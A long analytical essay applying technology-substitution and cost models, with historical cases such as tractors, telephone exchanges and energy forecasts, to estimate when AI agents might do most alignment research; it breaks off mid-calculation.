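Suppose agents did 5% of a laboratory's evaluation work last year and 10% this year. The odds have risen from 0.053 to 0.111, a factor of 2.11, so *k* is 0.75. For the agents' share to reach half, the odds have to rise another ninefold, which takes 2.9 years at the same rate.

A small error in the second figure changes the forecast a great deal:

| AI's share in the second year | *k* | Years from then until AI does half | Years from 10% to 90% |
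|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.50 | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 12% | 0.95 | 2.1 | 4.6 |

Errors of two percentage points are easy to make. If the laboratory classifies a random sample of 200 tasks and the true share is 10%, its estimate will be off by more than two points about a third of the time. The 5% figure has sampling error too. With 200 tasks in each year, the 95% range for *k* runs from just below zero to 1.5, so the data are consistent with no change in AI's share. With 2,000 tasks a year, the range narrows to between 0.5 and 1.0.

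More years of data also reduce the error in *k*. If each yearly measurement of the log odds is equally noisy, three measurements halve the error compared with two, and five cut it to less than a quarter. But neither larger samples nor more years of data correct for a change in definition. If staff used to count a task as AI's work only when an agent finished it, and now also count tasks an agent drafted, the share will jump even though nobody works differently.

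### Work that people keep

In *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil list the assumptions that Fisher and Pry stated explicitly. These are that a new technology competes with an old one to meet the same need, that it often replaces the old one completely, and that the fractional rate of substitution is proportional to how much of the old one remains. Fisher and Pry also assert that *k* stays constant once the substitution has begun.

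Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka (1996), in *Long-term diffusion factors of technological development*, derive the same curve another way, from a model of how a disease spreads. The derivation assumes a fixed population in which every pair of members meets equally often, a constant chance of infection at each meeting, and no recovery. Research groups can recover, however, by taking evaluation work back from agents after a bad failure.

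Complete replacement is the most doubtful assumption for alignment work, because laboratories may keep people on tasks where a mistake is dangerous or hard to detect. Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka describe Blackman's version, which caps the new method's share at *F* by replacing *f* / (1 − *f*) with *f* / (*F* − *f*). If people always keep 40% of the evaluation work in the example, *F* is 60%, and AI reaches half of the total after 4.1 years instead of 2.9. If people keep 55%, AI never reaches half.

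Early data can't show whether there is a ceiling. In the third year, the original curve predicts a share of 19.0%, the curve with a 60% ceiling predicts 18.3%, and the curve with a 45% ceiling predicts 17.8%. A forecaster would need data on many thousands of tasks to tell these apart, and so has to set the ceiling by judging which tasks people will keep.

The assumption that *k* stays constant is also doubtful. A new model can take over a category of tasks within weeks, and the share may then barely change until the next release.

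### What the curve does with Anthropic's figures

The share of AI research and development that Claude leads at Anthropic is the closest we have to a real data series. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share, the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute as three measures for the public. Treating the February figure as exactly 1% gives a *k* of about 7 a year, 13 times the value for Japanese detergent. On that curve, Claude would lead half of the work within two months of August and 90% by early 2027.

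The vague starting figure matters little. If the February share was really 0.1%, the halfway date comes less than a month earlier, because 26% is already well up the curve. The choice of curve is a bigger worry. Fisher and Pry's substitutions spread across whole markets of separate buyers, whereas one company can hand over an entire category of work by changing its procedures. Six months is also so short that one or two new models could explain most of the rise.

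How Anthropic built the measure may also affect the trend. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. If Anthropic updates those weights, a category will count for less once agents take it over, because staff will spend less time on it. The published share would then rise too slowly.

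Tadepalli estimates a share without a list of tasks, by assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The share of work AI can do then depends on how research time is divided between short and long tasks. Using the 96 METR tasks with measured human times, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60% of the work it previously couldn't, with a range equivalent to 30% to 73%. If horizons double every 131 days, the work AI can't do would shrink by about 92% a year, which roughly matches the late part of a Fisher–Pry curve with a *k* of 2.5. But this share counts work that AI can do about half the time, on software-like tasks. It doesn't measure who does the work or whether AI does it more cheaply.

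### How a difference in cost sets the speed

Fisher and Pry could measure *k* only after a substitution had started. Peterka's theory gives a way to calculate *k* from costs. The theory also appears in the theoretical volume of Marchetti and Nakicenovic's energy study.

Peterka assumes that producers spend their profits on expanding. Let *p* be the market price, *c* the cost of producing one unit, and *α* the investment needed to produce one more unit a year. Output then grows at a yearly rate of (*p* − *c*) / *α*. If the old and new methods sell at the same price and need the same investment, subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the price and leaves

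*k* = (*c*_old − *c*_new) / *α*

Suppose an accepted evaluation costs $1,200 with people and $900 with agents, and adding the capacity for one more evaluation a year costs $600 either way. Then *k* is 0.5, and the takeover from 10% to 90% lasts 8.8 years. If the cost per accepted evaluation with agents falls to $600, *k* doubles to 1.0 and the takeover lasts 4.4 years.

This formula links the cost models to the share models. When the two methods cost the same, *k* is zero and the shares don't change. When agents cost more, *k* is negative and their share shrinks. In Peterka's theory, AI's share therefore starts to rise without outside support at the cost crossing.

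The formula also works when costs change, because the forecaster can add up the values of *k* over time. Suppose agents have a 5% share at the crossing, their cost then falls by 40% a year, and *α* is half the human cost of one result. In the first year the cost difference is small, so the share rises only to 7.5%. It reaches 50% three years after the crossing, or four years after if agents start with a 1% share.

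Peterka also covers methods that require different investments to expand. When the whole market is growing, the method that is cheaper to expand has an advantage. Suppose adding capacity for one evaluation a year costs $1,200 by hiring and training people but $600 by setting up agents, and the field grows by about 65% a year (0.5 in logarithms). Growth then helps agents as much as a $300 advantage in unit cost would, so their share could rise even before they became cheaper per result.

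### Where Peterka's theory fits badly

In *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, Spinrad (1979) objected that this way of financing growth belongs to a centrally planned economy. In a market economy, investors move money in and out of an industry according to what they could earn elsewhere. Price is also nearly always above operating cost, so Peterka's equation predicts exponential growth even for an uneconomic technology. Spinrad proposed a market version in which the speed of substitution depends on each method's total cost, including capital, and on how fast the industry is growing. This version has the same mathematical form as Peterka's, so it also produces S-shaped curves, but it can give different dates for the same costs.

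In both versions, investment in each method is partly proportional to how much of it already exists. Spinrad points out that a company concerned only with profit would put all its new money into the cheapest method. The explanation given is caution, since it is safer to build what others have built before, and more experience makes the cost estimates more reliable. A laboratory would behave this way if it kept hiring people for a task because it knew what they deliver, even though agents appeared cheaper.

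The theory fits alignment research even less well, because this research usually has no selling price and no profits to reinvest. Companies and donors pay for it, and Peterka's simple model excludes permanent outside funding. The investment figure, *α*, is also hard to estimate. A team can rent more agents within minutes, so *α* for agents is mostly the cost of building scoring systems and training reviewers. If *α* is close to zero, the equations predict an almost instant switch, but they leave out trust and habit, which then determine the real speed. Peterka's formula is more useful for checking whether a fitted *k* is plausible than for predicting one.

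### Users who switch at different points

The economic historian Paul David used a threshold model in 1966 to explain why many farmers in the American Midwest waited until the 1850s to buy mechanical reapers, which had been on sale for years. A reaper cost the same however much grain a farmer grew, while the labour it saved increased with the area harvested. It was worth buying only above a certain size:

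threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper / labour cost saved per acre

David estimated that the threshold fell from 46.5 acres to about 35 during the 1850s, as harvest wages rose relative to the price of a reaper. Farmers were also planting more grain, so more of them passed the threshold.

Another economic historian, Alan Olmstead, objected in 1975 that farmers could share a reaper or hire a neighbour who owned one. Two farmers with 25 acres each would together have passed even the earlier threshold. If sharing was easy, farm size can't explain the delay, and Olmstead gave more weight to improvements in the machines.

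In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues applied the same reasoning to AI in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asking which visual tasks American firms could do more cheaply with AI than with workers. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a custom vision system. Across the economy, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks, mainly because of the large upfront cost of AI systems.

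That 23% is now out of date because Svanberg and colleagues priced systems that a firm had to adapt to one task. A firm can now rent a general model that reads images and pay for each use. Thousands of users split the cost of building the model, much as farmers split the cost of a reaper by sharing it. Each firm must still pay to connect the model to its equipment and check the output, which can cost too much for a small bakery.

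An alignment team has a similar threshold. Suppose adapting an agent system to a team's work costs $20,000 a year, and each accepted result costs $32 in fees and saves five hours of a researcher's time after checking. A team that pays researchers $150 an hour breaks even at 28 results a year, and one that pays $50 an hour breaks even at 92. If shared open-source tools cut the yearly cost to $2,000, the thresholds fall to about three and nine. Sharing tools could therefore bring small teams to the switching point sooner than cheaper tokens would.

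Dattee and colleagues use a more general rule of this kind in a simulation. Each buyer requires a minimum ratio of usefulness to price, and these minimums follow a bell curve across the population. As the technology improves, it meets the minimums of a few buyers, then many, then the last few. Adoption therefore follows an S-shaped curve even if no buyer imitates another. The curve will be far less smooth in a field with few employers. If five equally large laboratories do 80% of the work, AI's share rises by 16 percentage points each time one of them switches completely.

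Their simulation also includes the "sailing ship effect", in which makers of an old technology delay its replacement by improving it when a new one threatens them. Human researchers can delay their own replacement by using AI tools. If a tool helps a person finish an eight-hour task in four, the labor cost halves, and so does the price an agent working alone has to beat to replace that person.

### When researchers and compute substitute for each other

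A laboratory can also change its mix of researchers and compute without handing whole tasks to AI. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly that mix responds to their relative prices. An elasticity of 2 means that when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory uses about 2% more compute per researcher.

Take a laboratory that spends $1 million on researchers and $1 million on compute, and suppose the price of compute halves:

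| Elasticity | Compute per researcher | Spending on compute per $1 of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | $0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | $0.71 |
| 1 | Twice as much | $1.00 |
| 2.58 | 6 times as much | $2.99 |

Economists call two inputs substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The difference is large if AI makes research labour plentiful while compute stays scarce. With 100 times as much labour and the same compute, a standard formula that weights the two equally gives 35 times as much research effort at an elasticity of 2.58, twice as much at 0.5, and no gain at 0.

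Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the rental price of processors. Compute became much cheaper and the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

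Their second version changes the input to the number of experiments a company can afford at close to the size of the newest models, because researchers working on larger models may need larger experiments. The price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, because the models grew faster than compute became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

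The data are too weak to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of possible experiments stayed constant, so the estimate of −0.10 could be badly distorted if the true fraction changed over time. An error in the fraction would do little harm if the true fraction was constant. Their headcounts also mix researchers with sales and office staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

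### What this means for researchers after a cost crossing

If the elasticity is near 2.58, a laboratory can turn cheap AI labour into results without buying much more compute, for instance by having agents design smaller and better experiments. Once AI labour became cheaper than people, the laboratory would buy a great deal of it. Total spending on research labour might rise, but a person doing the same work as an agent could not expect to earn more than the agent costs.

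If the elasticity is near zero, the number of experiments a laboratory can run limits its research. Once agents become cheaper than people, the laboratory could replace people to save on pay, but adding agents would produce little extra research because they would be waiting for processors. People who choose experiments better than agents do would become more valuable, because each wasted experiment would use up scarce processor time.

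Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can replace human researchers completely. While agents can do only some tasks, the effect on people depends on how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli sets this elasticity between research tasks at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If AI did half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and researchers moved to the other half, total research output could rise at most 5.9-fold at an elasticity of 0.61, or twofold at 0. With 90% of tasks automated, the limits are about 370-fold at 0.61 and tenfold at 0. People still do all of the remaining tasks, so AI becoming cheaper on most tasks could raise the value of researchers who can do the rest. The 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of the whole economy, not from observing AI researchers, so it is a weak basis for predicting anyone's pay.

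### The data each model needs

| Model | Data needed | What exists for alignment work |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Pry curve | AI's share of one fixed type of task on at least three dates | No public series; Anthropic's shares cover all its AI research and development |
| Curve with a ceiling | The same, plus the share of work that people will keep | Judgments only |
| Peterka's formula | Cost of an accepted result for people and AI, and the investment needed to expand each | Rough costs for a few tasks; no investment figures |
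| Threshold model | Pay, number of results and set-up costs for many research groups | Some advertised salaries; no figures for the rest |
| Elasticity of substitution | Researcher hours, compute and the price of each, at several laboratories over time | Nothing specific to alignment; disputed estimates for AI companies as a whole |

Figures on how much staff use AI are easier to find, but they can't replace data on shares. In an Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work, including tasks they mostly did themselves. They also said that 27% of the work Claude helped with would not otherwise have been done. If both percentages refer to hours, leaving out that new work lowers the 60% to about 52%, which still measures only how much work Claude assisted with.

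Some of the missing data probably exist inside companies. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has not published its list of 378 task categories or the rating for each, so outsiders can't pick out the alignment work. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend running models for research, which would be needed to compare the costs of agents and staff.

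Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to measure the elasticity directly. A laboratory could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute, varying AI labour instead of human labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Managers of alignment teams could answer the same questions separately for evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability, which need different amounts of compute.

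For the share models, a team could start by logging, for every finished evaluation, whether a person or an agent did most of the work, how many hours people spent, and whether a reviewer accepted the result. In the earlier example, two years of records at 2,000 tasks a year would place *k* between 0.5 and 1.0. Few alignment teams finish that many evaluations, so several would have to agree on definitions and pool their logs.

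## How well substitution models fit past replacements

Fisher and Pry plotted 17 substitutions, from synthetic fibres to boat hulls, on one graph, and nearly all the points lay close to a single S-shaped curve. This is good evidence that the curve can describe a replacement after it has happened, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the curve to predict one.

Some of the agreement comes from the way they drew the graph. As Peterka explains, they rescaled time separately for each case. Zero is the date when the new method has half the market, and one unit is half the time it takes to go from 10% to 90%. On this scale, *T*, the formula for the new method's share *f* becomes

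*f* / (1 − *f*) = 9^*T*

so the share is 10% when *T* is −1, 50% when it is 0 and 90% when it is 1. Any symmetrical S-shaped curve passes through the same three points after this rescaling, so only the data in between and beyond them test the formula. The largest misses were for synthetic rubber, because a great effort went into promoting it during the Second World War.

Many of the 17 replacements were also unfinished when Fisher and Pry published in 1971, so their list includes forecasts as well as history. Each new method should have reached 90% of its market at the halfway date plus half the takeover time, and for at least seven of the 17, that date was still to come. Plastics were not due to reach even half of their market against metal in cars until 1981.

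At least one of those replacements, margarine for butter, later reversed. Since the mid-2000s, Americans have again eaten more butter than margarine. The formula can't produce such a reversal. Modis (2024), in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*, notes that Fisher and Pry themselves warned that a substitution may stop early in "locked" parts of a market.

The choice of cases matters even more, because a technology that reached 3% of its market and then faded would probably not appear on such a list. Suppose 34 technologies reached 3%, and 17 went on to win while the other 17 stalled. A study of only the winners would find that the curve was always right, even though forecasts made with it at 3% would have been wrong half the time.

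A close fit also makes the forecast look more precise than it is. *On a family of data-based transformed models useful in forecasting technological substitutions* points out that a market share in one year depends on the share the year before. Ordinary curve-fitting treats each year as independent evidence, so it overstates how much information twenty years of data contain.

### How long machines took to replace horses and people

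Knowing how long earlier replacements took once the machine was cheaper helps in forecasting alignment work. The dates in the table are approximate, and the first three rows are for the United States.

| Work replaced | When the machine became cheaper | When it did half the work | Lag | Main causes of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm horses, by tractors | 1910s to 1920s on large grain farms | About 1945 (est.) | 20 to 35 years | Small farms, low wages, limited early tractors |
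| Telephone operators, by automatic exchanges | About 1919 in large cities | By 1940 | About 20 years | New equipment for every exchange, changes throughout the company |
| Human computers, by electronic ones | About 1946 for long, repetitive calculations (est.) | Within a few years by number of calculations; about 1960 by hours of work (est.) | A few years, or about 15 | Few machines, slow programming |
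| Translators, by machine translation with human correction | By 2010 for some software manuals | No reliable date | Probably more than 10 years | Quality that varied by language and type of text |

Cars replaced horses faster than tractors did. *The Automobile Road to Technological Change* (Nakicenovic, 1986) found that cars replaced horses on American roads within a few decades, while new energy sources and new kinds of ship took about 80 years to replace old ones. Steamships made up 1% of American merchant tonnage in 1819, but sailing ships dominated until the 1880s. Many early steamships also carried sails, combining the old and new methods.

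One likely reason for the difference is that cars could use existing roads, while a new fuel needed its own mines or pipelines. Nakicenovic found that vehicles changed faster than the infrastructure around them. AI agents resemble cars in this respect because a laboratory can run them on computers it already rents.

It is hard to say when a car became cheaper than a horse. Ford sold the Model T for $850 in 1908 and for less than $300 by the mid-1920s, but a car also went farther and faster than a horse, which had to be fed even when it wasn't working. Two methods rarely deliver exactly the same thing, which makes it harder to tell from prices alone when one became cheaper than the other.

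Early tractors had a similar problem. They could plough but were little use among growing crops, so farmers kept horses for that work until general-purpose tractors appeared in the 1920s. In 1945 American farms had about 2.4 million tractors and 12 million horses and mules. If one tractor did the work of five horses, tractors were doing about half the work by then.

Some of that lag may be only apparent. The economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued in 2014 that changes in wages and tractor quality are enough to explain the slow spread. On their account, many farmers waited because a tractor, like the reaper before it, was not yet worth buying on their own farm.

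The telephone exchange is unusual because one company made most of the decisions. Almon Strowger patented an automatic switch in 1891, and small independent companies soon used it. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began replacing its operators only in 1919. It had automated more than half of its network by 1940 but did not finish until the late 1970s.

The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have studied why AT&T took so long to replace its telephone operators with automatic switching. The technology first became profitable in large cities, where connecting calls by hand was most complicated, and spread to smaller places as the equipment improved. AT&T had also built much of the company around its operators, so it had to adapt other parts of the business before the machines could work, and customers had to learn to dial.

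Human computers were people who did calculations for astronomers, engineers and armies. A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one artillery shell. ENIAC, an American electronic computer completed in 1945, took about 30 seconds, but preparing it for a new problem could take days. If we assume that a person cost $1 an hour and ENIAC $100 an hour, each path cost $20 by hand and $0.83 by machine. If we also assume that preparation cost $2,000, ENIAC was cheaper only for jobs of more than about 104 paths. Armies needed thousands of paths for a single set of firing tables, so at these prices ENIAC would have been cheaper for that work.

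The date at which machines did half of all calculation depends on whether one counts calculations or jobs. ENIAC was about 2,400 times as fast as a person, so a few such machines could do most of the world's calculations while most human calculators still had their jobs. Forecasters of alignment work must also choose what to count. If agents run a thousand quick audits while people run ten careful ones, agents do 99% of the audits but perhaps little of the work that a safety team relies on.

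William Nordhaus, an economist who traced the cost of computing back to hand calculation, found that progress sped up sharply around the Second World War. A trend fitted to mechanical calculators in 1940 would have missed this change. The Computer Boys' *Dangerous S-Curves Ahead!*, a post on the history of computing, warns that a single curve for "computing" combines several machines with different histories, and that people can draw such a curve to support almost any argument.

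Translation has the longest record of early disappointment. In 1966 an American government committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. In 2010 Mirko Plitt and François Masselot tested a later system at the software company Autodesk, where translators corrected the machine's drafts. The translators completed 74% more text on average, which cut the time per word by 43%. The machine cost very little to run, so the cost ratio was about 0.57, nearly all of it for human time.

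The gain at Autodesk varied widely between translators, and company manuals are easier to translate than novels or contracts. Correcting machine drafts became far more common after neural networks improved them in about 2016. Nobody seems to have counted the world's translated words well enough to say when machine drafts became the starting point for half of them. If that happened in the early 2020s, it came more than ten years after the Autodesk test.

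### Marchetti's forecast of the world's energy

The best-known substitution model to fail described the world's energy sources. In the 1970s Cesare Marchetti, a physicist at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. Fisher and Pry's formula allows only two competitors, so the institute's researchers extended it. In the extended model, the market shares of new fuels rise along S-curves and those of old fuels fall along them, while the oldest fuel that is still growing takes the remaining share.

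Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined about 300 cases and reported consistently good fits. Worldwide, a fuel needed about 100 years to grow from 1% to 50% of the market. Wars and depressions seemed to disrupt this trend only temporarily. The pattern was so regular that they suspected the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock".

They also ran a hindcast, fitting the curves to data from 1900 to 1920 only and comparing them with what followed. Natural gas had just 2% of the market by 1920, yet after 50 years its curve was off by only about 7%. But they did this in the 1970s, when they already knew which fuels had mattered and which type of curve suited those fuels, and a forecaster in 1920 would have had to guess both.

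The real forecast did much worse. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared it with the actual shares at the end of the century:

| Fuel | Forecast share | Actual share | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | About 37% | 12 too low |
| Natural gas | 52% | About 25% | 27 too high |
| Coal | 10% | About 25% | 15 too low |

After the mid-1980s, the fuels' shares hardly moved. An S-curve model requires the replacing fuel to keep gaining share, so a long standstill is as strong evidence against the model as a reversal would be.

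Modis, a forecaster who has used such curves for decades, finds the first deviations in the mid-1960s, before Marchetti published, particularly for coal and gas. Supporters expected the deviations to disappear. In 1986, Nakicenovic pointed out that American fuels had sometimes left their curves for more than two decades and then returned, and suggested that coal and gas might be doing so again. A forecast that allows for departures that long takes more than two decades to disprove, so it is of little use to anyone who has to act sooner. According to Modis, the institute was still publishing the unchanged model in 2002.

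Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy, was among the first to say that the model itself was wrong. Devezas and colleagues quote his argument that after 1973 "many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale". His explanations include the worldwide revival of coal, the stagnation of nuclear power and the collapse of the Soviet Union. A curve fitted to past shares can't account for such changes.

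In *Energy at the Crossroads*, Smil (2006) harshly criticizes long-range energy forecasts of every kind. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but by Smil's figures it had 81.5. Smil agrees with Marchetti that changing an energy system takes many decades, but rejects the idea that the pace and direction are fixed in advance. Berkeley Lab draws a similar lesson from past energy forecasts, advising forecasters not to assume "fixed laws of human behavior".

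### Attempts to repair the energy model

Devezas and colleagues defend the idea that energy sources compete, but argue that Marchetti left out efficiency, which they count as if it were another source. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, people replaced some fuel with better insulation, engines and machinery. The world's economic output per unit of energy rose by about 45% between 1970 and 2000.

If output per unit of energy has risen 1.5-fold, the adjustment divides each fossil fuel's share by 1.5. A share of 45% becomes 30%, and the other 15 points are counted as efficiency's share. With efficiency included, the shares again look like a series of S-curves.

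The adjustment makes economic sense, because saving fuel and buying fuel can meet the same need, but it is a weak defence of the forecast. Nobody had included efficiency in the 1970s, when it would have changed the prediction, and efficiency's share comes from rough estimates of world output. Devezas and colleagues also needed an official projection of energy use up to 2020 to complete their curves.

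They also tried treating oil and gas as one fuel, because companies extract and transport them in similar ways. Modis objects that this makes the model fit only until the mid-1970s, and instead combines coal with oil because both are heavy polluters. This gives fairly straight lines from 1965 to 2020, except for nuclear power. Five or six fuels can be grouped in many ways, so someone who tries several groupings will probably find one that fits.

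Modis's version extends the trend of 2012 to 2020 and forecasts that coal and oil together will supply 332 exajoules in 2025, slightly less than in 2022. Dalrymple (2026) reports that coal, oil and gas all reached record highs in 2025. A forum post by DB2 (2026), quoting the Energy Institute's annual statistics, gives 201 exajoules for oil and 166 for coal, or 367 in total. After five years, the forecast was about 10% too low and had wrongly predicted a decline.

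Other logistic energy forecasts have had trouble with nuclear power. International Futures' *Energy Forecasts* describes a 1996 forecast by Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka in which oil, gas and nuclear power each have about 30% of the market in 2050, even after they made their assumptions about nuclear power less favourable. Nuclear power supplied 5% in 2025, according to the same forum post.

Someone forecasting AI's share of alignment research could make the same mistakes. If agents' share of "evaluation" stopped rising, the forecaster could split evaluation into simple and difficult tests, or count people who use AI tools as a third competitor. Either change might be reasonable, but a forecaster who makes it after seeing the data has made a new forecast, and the old one has still failed. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down the categories before collecting the shares.

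### How much of the curve a forecaster needs to see

Early data can't reveal a ceiling because an S-curve starts out almost exactly like exponential growth. A logistic curve falls below an exponential that started at the same rate, and the percentage shortfall always equals the percentage of the ceiling reached. The curve is only 5% below the exponential at 5% of the ceiling, and 50% below it at half the ceiling.

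This gives a rough rule for the error. If the early growth rate is known exactly, the percentage error in the estimated ceiling is the percentage error in the latest measurement divided by the fraction of the ceiling reached. For a measurement that is off by 10%:

| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Approximate error in the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 5% | 200% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 62% | 16% |
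| 90% | 11% |

The problem is worse than the first row shows. At 5% of the ceiling, a measurement that is 10% too high makes growth look faster than exponential, so the data seem to show no ceiling.

In 1994, Alain Debecker and Modis fitted about 35,000 simulated curves and found that forecasters can usually estimate the ceiling to within 20% (at 90% confidence) if their data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Modis later applied their tables to the world's total energy use, which had covered 62% of its fitted curve by 2020. Even with data going back to 1860, the ceiling was uncertain by 14% either way and the midpoint by six years.

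Forecasters should treat those ranges as minimums. The simulations assume that the true process follows a logistic curve, so the ranges account for measurement error but not for the kind of change that ruined Marchetti's forecast. Modis gives no ranges for the shares of individual fuels, arguing that nobody can reliably quantify their additional uncertainties.

A share of work can't exceed 100%, which rules out the largest of these errors but still leaves a wide range of possible ceilings.

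The logistic is also only one kind of S-curve. Others rise quickly and then slow down gradually, or do the reverse. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 growth curves from earlier work and sorted them into three classes by when growth is fastest. In tests on simulated data, the right class was easier to identify than the best curve. Averaging the forecasts of several plausible curves tended to work better than relying on any one of them.

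For alignment work, a forecaster could fit three curves to the same shares: one that is symmetrical, one that slows early and one that slows late. If the curves give halfway dates that are years apart, the data aren't yet enough to determine the halfway date, however well each curve fits.

### Forecasting how old technologies decline

Most tests of substitution models follow the new technology. *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) followed the old one, which is closer to the question of how much alignment work people will still do. The study used 25 records of decline, including steam locomotives, dial-up internet and black-and-white televisions. It fitted each curve to data from before the old technology had lost half of its peak share, then forecast up to four periods (usually years) ahead.

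The fits were nearly perfect, with the logistic curve explaining 98% of the variation on average. The forecasts were much less accurate:

| Periods ahead | Logistic curve: average error, as a percentage of the actual share | Straight line: the same | Logistic curve: error relative to assuming no change | Straight line: the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12% | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 21% | 21% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
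| 3 | 29% | 44% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 39% | 51% | 0.45 | 0.44 |

In the last two columns, a value of 1 means the method did no better than assuming the share would not change. For one period ahead, the logistic curve did slightly worse than that. A straight line through the last three points did far better, because an S-curve is almost straight near its middle. By the fourth period, the two methods were about equal on this measure.

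The percentage errors grow partly because the shares shrink. A 5-point error is 12.5% of a 40% share but 50% of a 10% share. The better methods missed by less than nine percentage points on average, even four periods ahead. That accuracy would help a team plan next year's hiring, although the forecasts began when the old technology had already lost almost half of its share.

MacRae chose the 25 records from more than 250, and each had to show a dominant technology that had clearly lost ground to a new one. The test therefore measures how well a forecaster can predict the course of a decline already under way. It can't show how often an apparent decline stops or reverses.

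Some declines slowed well short of zero. In 2016, the share of cassette players in Morocco was levelling off at about 28%, and the share of video recorders in Denmark at about 47%. The curves fitted these two declines less well than most. If human researchers keep a similar share of some alignment tasks, a curve that falls to zero will underestimate how many people the work needs.

Two simpler methods were competitive with the fitted curves. The first was to use the average path of the other 24 declines, adjusted for their different speeds, which was about as accurate as the best curves. The second was to have British managers with forecasting experience predict 12 of the declines. Managers who saw the data as a table of numbers did better than any of the growth curves and better than managers who saw the same data as a graph.

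A laboratory could use the first of these methods once it has handed several kinds of task over to agents. The average of those handovers might predict the next one better than a curve fitted to the next handover's first three or four data points.

### The replacement most like alignment research

Alignment research has few buyers, the new method for doing it is software, and its output is often hard to check. Of the past replacements, tractors resemble this case least, because millions of farmers each had to buy a machine and anyone could see whether it had ploughed the field.

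AT&T is the best guide to how a few large buyers behave. Its share of automatic telephones rose whenever it converted a city, and its decision to start converting affected most of the country. The 20-year lag is a poor guide to the speed of AI adoption, though, because AT&T had to build and install equipment in every exchange, while a laboratory that has tested an agent on one evaluation can run a hundred copies the same day. The share of AI research that Claude leads at Anthropic has already risen faster than any share in these histories.

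Like AT&T, though, a laboratory needs to reorganise. If its researchers design experiments, judge results and train junior colleagues as part of the same work, and an agent takes over only the experiments, the laboratory must find another way to do the judging and training. The laboratory also has to decide who is responsible for a missed flaw.

The human computers are the closest match for outcome-gradable tasks. People could check a machine's calculation by repeating it or working out a few values by hand. Machines could therefore take over most of the calculations soon after they became cheaper, and the total number of calculations grew enormously. Automatic scoring of training methods could have the same effect.

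Translation is the closest match for all other alignment work, which probably includes most of what safety teams care about. A machine draft costs almost nothing, so the saving depends on how long a person takes to correct it. A customer who can't read the original may miss a serious error, just as a laboratory may not notice that an evaluation measures the wrong thing. The saving also varies by type of text, as it does by alignment task.

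Translation may still be too optimistic a guide to alignment research, because someone who knows both languages can check any sentence against the original. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in some alignment research even experts make systematic errors. For such tasks, agents could look cheaper than people for years before a careful laboratory had good reason to give them most of the work.

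## How far apart the estimated dates and error bands are

No alignment task has a cost record long enough to fit a trend to, so the examples in this section use invented starting costs. They illustrate the method and are not forecasts for any real task. All of them start in December 2026 and assume that the human cost stays the same.

### A task that costs ten times as much with AI

Suppose an accepted result costs $60,000 with AI and $6,000 with a person, including failed attempts, experiment compute and review. The gap in log cost is ln 10, or 2.30. If the AI cost falls fivefold a year, its logarithm falls by ln 5, or 1.61, each year. The two costs meet after 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, which puts the median date in May 2028.

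The chance that AI is cheaper at any other date depends on the spread of possible costs. This example assumes data on five yearly changes and an autocorrelation of 0.63, which Farmer and Lafond chose to match forecast errors for older technologies. The bracketed term in their error formula is then 1.16 after one year, 3.92 after two and 7.36 after three. The standard deviation of the forecast is the volatility times the square root of this term.

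None of their technologies improved fivefold a year, so the volatility must be estimated by extrapolating one of their two fits. The curve gives a volatility of 0.71, and the straight line gives 1.24.

With a volatility of 0.71, the calculation for the second year is:

- AI's expected lead in log cost is 2 × 1.61 − 2.30 = 0.92.
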